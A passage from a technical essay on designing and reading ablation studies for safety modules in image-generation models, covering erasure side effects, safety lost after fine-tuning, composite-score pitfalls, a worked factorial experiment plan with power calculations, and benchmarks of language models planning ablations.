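They also looked for attribute leakage, where a property of the erased object moves to another object. For instance, after "couch" is erased, a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant can produce a blue plant. They report increased leakage of 17.13% to 26.08%, depending on the method. A nudity detector wouldn't detect this kind of error, and FID probably wouldn't either.

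### Safety lost after harmless fine-tuning

Operators often fine-tune an image model after release, for example to teach it a new style. Alam and colleagues tested whether safety training survives this when the new data contain nothing harmful and have no connection to the erased concepts. Their measure is the change in the harmfulness score h, the percentage of harmful pictures on a fixed set of harmful prompts:

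Δ = h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning often broke the models' safety protections. In the reported examples, models protected with ESD, AdvUnlearn, STEREO and RECE produced safe pictures before fine-tuning and harmful ones afterwards. The harmful pictures were still coherent and high-quality, so an operator who checked only quality wouldn't notice the change.

LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, preserved safety better than full fine-tuning for most of the robust methods. Methods that were weak to begin with failed with both types of fine-tuning.

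An ablation that tests only the freshly trained module can't detect a regression that appears after a later update. Two versions may have the same unsafe rate at release but very different rates after the update. To find out whether a loss makes safety last, an experimenter should give every version the same harmless fine-tuning and then measure the unsafe rate again.

### What a combined score hides

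With so many measures, it is tempting to combine them into one number. Alam and colleagues use the harmonic mean of safety S, prompt adherence P, image quality Q and robustness to harmless fine-tuning R:

SPQR = 4 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/Q + 1/R)

Methods can be ranked by a single number, and the harmonic mean penalises imbalance. A model that produced only noise might have S = 1 and P = 0.1. The ordinary average is 0.55, but the harmonic mean is 0.18.

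The combined number doesn't show which part caused a low score. If we combine Yousaf and colleagues' results in the same way, taking the harmonic mean of the share of safe pictures and the share of the original TIFA score retained, AdvUnlearn gets 0.90 and RECE gets 0.89. But AdvUnlearn is almost perfectly safe and loses a sixth of its TIFA score, while RECE keeps nearly all of its TIFA score and still produces unsafe pictures 18% of the time.

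The scaling of each part also determines the result. Alam and colleagues define robustness as

R = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ))

so a method that loses no safety at all gets 0.5, not 1. Suppose the other three parts are all 0.9. Without any loss of safety, the combined score is 0.75. If h then rises by five percentage points and Δ is 5, as the printed formulas imply, the score falls to 0.03. If Δ is expressed as the fraction 0.05, the score falls only to 0.74. The same regression is either decisive or almost invisible, depending on the unit.

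Quality has a different problem. It is close to 1 for the method with the best FID in the comparison and 0.001 for the one with the worst, with the others spaced evenly by FID in between. The method with the worst FID can therefore never score above 0.004 overall, however safe it is and however small its FID disadvantage. A method's score also depends on which rivals are in the comparison. In this invented example, B has the best FID of all the methods:

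| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Prompt adherence | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Robustness | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| FID | 18 | 16 |
| Combined score if the worst rival has an FID of 20 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Combined score if the worst rival has an FID of 36 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Adding one poorly performing method to the comparison puts A ahead of B, although neither A nor B has changed. Setting the best and worst FID values beforehand would prevent this.

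## What the cases share, and a worked ablation plan

The table compares thirteen published ablations by what each design managed to separate.

| Case | Part tested | Design | What it separated | What stayed confounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion | Presets | Several settings changed at once | Safety and quality of each preset | Warm-up, scale, threshold, momentum |
| SP-Guard | Guidance schedule | Sweep | Sensitivity to the schedule's maximum | Risk score and mask |
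| SafeCFG | Redirector | Component swap at several scales | Redirector from ordinary guidance | Recognising harm and reversing guidance |
| EraseAnything on FLUX | Guidance during training | One setting changed | Training guidance from sampling guidance | Weaker guidance and mismatch with sampling |
| Detect-and-Guide | Two strength rules | Leave-one-out | Overall effect of each rule | Rule and total correction |
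| SafeCtrl | Mask | Leave-one-out, same weights | Mask from training | Location and total correction |
| ASCG | Gate and mask | Two-by-two | Main effects and interaction | Mask and extra strength inside it |
| EBSG | Gate and two probes | Leave-one-out | Overlap of the probes | Gate's timing and duration |
| T2S2 | Trigger | Adaptive step or fixed step | Choice of step from intervening at all | Timing and sharpness of the estimate |
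| SAGE | Two auxiliary losses | Two-by-two | Overlap of the losses | Losses, their weights, training seed |
| No Safe Dose | Unsafe training images | Two-by-two and a longer run | Share from number and exposure | Text encoder and training seed |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Whole exchange as input | Successive systems | Compute saved by the probe | Input, classifier size, guarded model |
| BECON | Two kinds of loss term | Two-by-two, three seeds | Main effects | Interaction and chance |

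In five of these cases (EraseAnything, Detect-and-Guide, SafeCtrl, ASCG and EBSG), changing the part also changed how much the module intervened. Studies of language-model classifiers can avoid a similar problem by setting every version to the same false-refusal rate, but image studies seldom use an equivalent. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) uses a similar control, comparing the removal of every component of one type with the removal of the same number of randomly chosen units. That study has at least 84 conditions per model, and to save computation, some of its mathematics tests use only 50 questions, which gives their scores a standard error of up to 7 points.

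Parts overlap in some of the cases but not in others. EBSG's two probes largely duplicate each other, and so do SAGE's two losses on TIFA. In ASCG and BECON the parts seem to reinforce each other, although chance could explain much of that. Filtering the training data and using a safety-tuned text encoder have roughly additive effects. Parts that do the same job may be more likely to overlap, but these few cases can't establish that, so an experimenter has to measure interactions.

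Components also differ in what they improve. SafeCtrl's mask and SafeGuider's gate hardly changed safety but protected harmless pictures or saved time, while EBSG's gate improved the safety rate too. An ablation therefore needs both harmful and harmless prompts.

None of these designs crosses more than two parts, and only the BECON study trained every version with several seeds. The plan below is for an invented module with four parts. It crosses more than two of them and trains every version with several seeds.

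### The module and its off states

Suppose a developer adds a small network to Stable Diffusion. At each step, the network reads the prompt embedding and the latent, which is the partly denoised image in compressed form. It outputs a correction d and a risk score r between 0 and 1. The diffusion model's own attention layers supply a mask M, and the module computes

safe prediction = guided prediction − a · r · M ⊙ d

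where a sets the overall strength. During training, a preservation loss pulls the correction towards zero on harmless prompts.

| Part | Off state | What the control keeps equal | When the change happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, latent input | Network retrained with this input always at zero | Network size, data, number of updates | Training |
| A, adaptive scale | One constant in place of r | Total correction on harmful prompts | Sampling |
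| M, mask | One value for every cell | Total correction on harmful prompts | Sampling |
| P, preservation loss | Network retrained with this loss at weight zero | Harmful examples, number of updates | Training |

Zero is a safe replacement for the latent because the retrained network never learns to expect anything else.

The experimenter keeps the total correction equal by adjusting a in every version until the root-mean-square correction is the same on a set of harmful tuning prompts. If r takes the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 equally often and the corrections otherwise have the same length, the matching constant is 0.43, compared with a plain average of 0.40. The matching uses only harmful prompts because several of the parts are meant to reduce the correction on harmless ones.

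The developer can switch each part on or off independently here. If the network computed the mask from the latent, there would be no sensible version with the mask but without the latent.

Turning all four parts off still leaves a module that applies a constant correction everywhere. The unprotected model is therefore a separate reference.

### Sixteen combinations, or eight

Each cell names the parts that are on. The rows are trained networks and the columns are sampling settings.

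| Trained with | Neither A nor M | A | M | A and M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither L nor P | **none** | A | M | **AM** |
| L | L | **LA** | **LM** | LAM |
| P | P | **AP** | **MP** | AMP |
| L and P | **LP** | LAP | LMP | **LAMP** |

The main effect of L is the average result of the eight versions with L minus the average result of the eight without it. Each main effect uses all sixteen versions, whereas a leave-one-out effect uses only two.

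The eight versions in bold form a half fraction, which contains every combination with an even number of parts on. Krishnamachari suggests fractional designs for cases where the full grid costs too much. Each part is on in four of the eight versions, so all four main effects can still be estimated, but some effects become impossible to tell apart. Statisticians call such effects aliased:

| Effect | Aliased with |
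|---|---|
| Main effect of L | Three-way interaction of A, M and P |
| Main effect of A | Three-way interaction of L, M and P |
| Main effect of M | Three-way interaction of L, A and P |
| Main effect of P | Three-way interaction of L, A and M |
| Interaction of L and A | Interaction of M and P |
| Interaction of L and M | Interaction of A and P |
| Interaction of L and P | Interaction of A and M |

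The interaction of L and A is calculated by comparing the versions where L and A match (both on or both off) with the versions where they differ. In the bold cells, L and A match exactly when M and P match, so the interaction of M and P is calculated from the same eight numbers in the same way. The result is the sum of the two interactions.

The half fraction is reasonable for finding main effects if three-way interactions are small, but it is a poor choice for studying overlap. In SAGE, the interaction on TIFA was larger than either main effect, so an experimenter can't assume that one of two aliased interactions is negligible. Running the other eight versions later would separate them.

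The half fraction also needs all four trained networks, because every row contains two bold cells, so it reduces sampling but not training. Using only two networks would leave L and P aliased with each other, or leave one of them untested.

### How many prompts and seeds

Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a fall in the unsafe rate from 10% to 7%. For a 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real), the number of prompts needed in each of two unpaired groups is

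n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.07, this is 7.85 × 0.1551/0.0009, or about 1,350 prompts.

Pairing reduces the number of pictures needed. For paired measurements, Krishnamachari gives n = 7.85 · (s/Δ)², where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and Δ is the effect to detect. If a part repairs 5% of the pictures and breaks 2%, s² is 0.07 − 0.03² = 0.0691 and n is about 600. If it repairs 8% and breaks 5%, the net gain is still 3 percentage points, but n rises to about 1,130. A small pilot can show which case is closer.

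Measuring an interaction as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many prompts.

The plan uses 500 prompts each for nudity, violence and self-harm, plus 1,000 harmless captions. The 1,500 harmful prompts are enough even if pairing brings no benefit.

Each of the five training seeds gets a different fifth of these prompts, and all 16 versions from that seed use the same prompts and starting noise. Each version then has 1,500 harmful pictures spread over five trained networks.

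Training variation affects L and P much more than A and M. Turning the mask on or off leaves the trained network unchanged, so most of that network's random peculiarities cancel out. For L and P, the experimenter has to compare different networks. If training runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and pairing works as in the 600-prompt example, the main effect of L has a standard error of at most about

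√(1.5²/5 + 0.68²) = 0.95 points

Detecting a 3-point effect with 80% power requires a standard error of at most 3/2.8 = 1.07 points, so five seeds are enough. If the standard deviation is 2 points, as Friedrich and colleagues' results on filtered data suggest, the experimenter would need six seeds.

### Rules to fix before the experiment

The experimenter tunes each of the four networks with four trial training runs, each using different settings. Each of the 16 versions then gets five trials of its sampling settings, such as the step at which the correction begins. All trials use the same 200 tuning prompts, half of them harmful. Among the trials whose TIFA score is within 2 points of the best, the experimenter keeps the setting with the lowest unsafe rate. The experimenter also readjusts *a* each time, because tuning would otherwise undo the matching.

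**Non-inferiority margins.** A non-significant difference may only mean the test was too small. Krishnamachari therefore recommends declaring the largest acceptable loss, or margin, in advance and checking whether the whole 95% confidence interval stays within it. For utility, the margin here is 2 points on TIFA, less than half the 4.7 points that Yousaf and colleagues measured for DES. TIFA is better for this purpose than FID or CLIPScore, although all twelve earlier safety methods that Yousaf and colleagues list were evaluated with one or both.

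The safety criterion is that the unsafe rate may not rise by more than 2 percentage points in any category. Suppose a change makes 2.5% of the pictures in a category safe and another 2.5% unsafe, leaving the unsafe rate unchanged. Showing that this change stays within the margin takes about 980 prompts for 80% power. But all three categories have to pass, and three independent tests with 80% power each would all succeed only about half the time. Raising the joint power to 80% takes about 1,480 prompts per category. With 500 prompts per category, the main experiment can detect large regressions but will often fail to rule out small ones.

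**Multiple comparisons.** The four main effects on the overall unsafe rate are the primary tests. Holm's method sorts their p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/4, the second with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The 24 secondary tests cover each part's effect in each category, and the six two-way interactions on both the unsafe rate and TIFA. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among the secondary results counted as significant. It finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 · i/24, and counts the i results with the smallest p-values as significant. The non-inferiority tests need no correction if all of them must pass.

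Even with these corrections, finding that several components each have a significant effect doesn't show which one matters most. *YouRA* (2026), which describes an automated research system, reports removing four components, one at a time, over 30 matched combinations of language model and task. Each removal lowered the score significantly after Holm's correction, but no two removals differed significantly from each other (every corrected p-value was 1.000).

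After the ablation, the experimenter runs a final test comparing the chosen version with the complete module, using newly trained networks and prompts not used earlier. The test has 1,500 prompts per harm category and 1,500 harmless captions.

If the chosen version needs its own training, even this test is too small for the safety margin. With five seeds per version and a standard deviation of 1 point between training runs, training variation alone gives the difference a standard error of 0.63 points, which is above the 0.58 the margin allows. The experimenter would need more seeds or a wider margin.

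### Sharing networks cuts the cost

The 16 versions require only four trained networks per seed, rather than 16, because A and M change only the sampling. The table assumes that one training run takes six hours and that generating one picture takes 5.7 seconds, the time Na and colleagues measured for Safe Latent Diffusion. The table includes tuning but not the final test.

| | 16 separate systems | 16 versions, shared networks | Half fraction, shared networks |
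|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 144 | 36 | 36 |
| Pictures | 68,800 | 59,200 | 31,200 |
| Hours on one graphics processor | 972 | 309 | 265 |

Sharing the networks saves about two thirds of the time. Halving the number of versions saves only another 44 hours and gives up separate estimates of the two-way interactions, so it isn't worth doing here. Halving would make more sense for a module whose parts all act during sampling.

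### Reading the results

The table shows invented main effects. Each figure is the average change in unsafe rate or TIFA score, in percentage points, from adding the part. For A and M, the 95% margins of error are 0.9 points for all harm, 1.6 for each category and 0.8 for TIFA. For L and P, they are larger, at 1.3, 1.8 and 1.2 points, because training variation adds to the error.

| Part added | All harm | Nudity | Violence | Self-harm | TIFA |
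|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, latent input | −3.2 | −3.0 | −3.4 | −3.2 | −0.3 |
| A, adaptive scale | −1.6 | −4.3 | −3.1 | +2.6 | +0.4 |
| M, mask | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| P, preservation loss | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.9 |

The latent input lowers the unsafe rate by similar amounts in all three categories. It could lower TIFA by as much as 1.5 points, which is within the 2-point margin. The developer should keep the latent input.

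The adaptive scale also lowers the overall unsafe rate, but it raises the rate for self-harm by between 1.0 and 4.2 points. A reader who saw only the first and last columns would miss this and recommend the adaptive scale. The rise is unlikely to be chance, because its p-value of about 0.0015 is below 0.05 divided by 24, the number of secondary tests. One possible cause is that the training data contained few self-harm examples, so the network gives those prompts low risk scores. The constant scale would then correct them more strongly than the adaptive one. With 60 prompts per category, the size that Kil and colleagues used, a rise of 2.6 points would be fewer than two pictures.

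The mask leaves the overall unsafe rate about the same and raises TIFA by 2.4 points, so its benefit is that it protects harmless pictures. The control applies the same total correction on harmful prompts, so a weaker correction there can't explain the gain. The interval for violence reaches +2.1, just over the safety margin. The final test therefore has to rule out harm from the mask, although this result doesn't show that the mask causes any.

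The preservation loss raises the TIFA score when the mask is absent, although its average effect seems too small to measure. Averaged over the other two parts, TIFA is 70.0 with neither the mask nor the loss, 72.2 with the loss alone, 73.7 with the mask alone and 73.3 with both. The loss adds 2.2 points without the mask and lowers the score by 0.4 with it. The difference between these effects, the interaction, is −2.6 points, with a margin of error of 1.6. The developer could consider dropping the loss, but only if the mask stays.

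The half fraction would have given only the sum of this interaction and the one between L and A, so the developer couldn't have told whether the mask made the loss unnecessary or the adaptive scale depended on the latent.

A sensible next version would keep the adaptive scale but set a minimum value for r, so that every prompt flagged as possibly harmful gets more than a negligible correction. The minimum needs tuning to avoid damaging harmless pictures. This change affects only sampling, so both versions in the final test can use the same five new networks. That test would take 30 hours of training and 19 hours of sampling.

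### A plan for a small budget

A developer with one trained network can test all four combinations of A and M without further training. A fifth version would feed the complete module with latents from other prompts at the same timestep. With 200 prompts per harm category and 300 harmless captions, testing all five versions takes 4,500 pictures and about seven hours.

This plan can't test the preservation loss, and its results, including those for the latent, apply only to the existing network. It could also easily miss the self-harm regression of 2.6 points, since a paired comparison of two versions on 200 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points if 5% of the outcomes change.

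Using fewer sampling steps would further reduce the compute the test needs. Kil and colleagues found that EBSG with 10 steps matched or beat the other sampling-time methods with 50, at more than three times their speed. But an ablation at 10 steps may not predict the results at 50, so it is safer to save compute by testing fewer versions.

### How well AI models plan ablations

*AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tests whether language models can propose useful ablations. In the first task, which covers 83 papers with 230 ablations, the model reads a paper up to the end of its method section and proposes five ablations. Judge models then compare these with the ablations in the full paper. In the second task, the model reads one of 350 conference submissions and proposes two missing ablations, which the judges compare with the reviewers' requests.

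The best model, GPT-5.4, found 45% of the target ablations on average over the two tasks, and about a third of its proposals matched a target. Ten doctoral students did better on a small sample of the first task, with an F1 score of 0.66 compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4. The F1 score combines the share of targets found with the share of proposals that matched.

Models were better at proposing to remove a part than to modify or replace one. The modifications they proposed were often changes to a numerical setting rather than meaningful alternatives. This is a serious weakness when planning ablations of safety modules, because a matched control is usually a replacement.

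The benchmark treats published ablations as the correct answers, but many of them don't separate important explanations, so a plan that is better than the published one could score poorly. But this probably doesn't explain most of the misses. Abramovich and Chechik examined 105 proposals from GPT-5.4 by hand and found that 58 matched the paper and only 7 of the other 47 were valuable.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ABGEN*, set an easier task by naming the part to ablate and asking for a detailed design. Experts rated designs for 100 examples from language-processing papers, scoring each design's importance, soundness and consistency with the original experiment. The best model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, averaged 4.11 out of 5, and human experts averaged 4.80 on a smaller sample. Common faults included contradicting the original set-up, testing only part of the component and leaving out experimental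 groups.

On designs that had failed, up to 50 words of expert feedback raised GPT-4o's soundness score from 2.0 to 4.6. Automatic judges were much less reliable, and the best one's overall scores correlated at only 0.31 with the experts'.

A newer paper, *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), tested seven models on writing complete experimental plans based on 300 papers. On the ablation part, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 3.99 out of 5, GPT-5.2 scored 3.60 and the weakest models scored about 2.4. No model scored above 3 on choosing datasets, baselines or metrics. Web search didn't improve total scores, and with it GPT-5.2's ablation score fell to 2.93. GPT-5.2 was also the only judge, so these scores should be read with some caution, given what Zhao and colleagues found. All three tests used models that are now out of date, so current models may plan better.

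Other systems run the ablations as well. *AblateCell* (Xia, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reproduces biology models, then chooses which parts to remove by weighing the expected effect against the computation required. On three code repositories, it identified the critical parts with 93.3% accuracy. But the paper uses a leave-one-out measure, counting a part as critical if removing it changes the score by at least 5%. In the overlapping module from the first section, removing either part alone lowers the share of safe outputs by only 2.4% in relative terms, so neither would count as critical.

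*ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a research system in which one agent plans ablations, another runs them and a third decides whether to revise the method. The system then plans new ablations for the revised method. This loop can remove useless parts, but it also makes ablation a form of tuning, so the final version needs a test on data not used in the revisions.

The most recent evidence, from *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), is about choosing experiments in general. *ACED* gave agents simulated production systems that had begun to fail. Each agent could run 15 experiments on about 25 controls before recommending a repair. GPT-6 Astra both repaired the system and explained the fault correctly in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%.

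In systems where two controls worked mainly in combination, GPT-6 Astra's repairs succeeded 61% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol's 50% and Claude Opus 5.5's 3%. In systems where two independent faults each caused part of the loss, none of the three models succeeded more than 6% of the time. The figures for the two GPT models come from only six systems of each kind, with three runs per system. Chen and colleagues found that the strongest models usually tested the right controls but often missed the combination or setting that worked.
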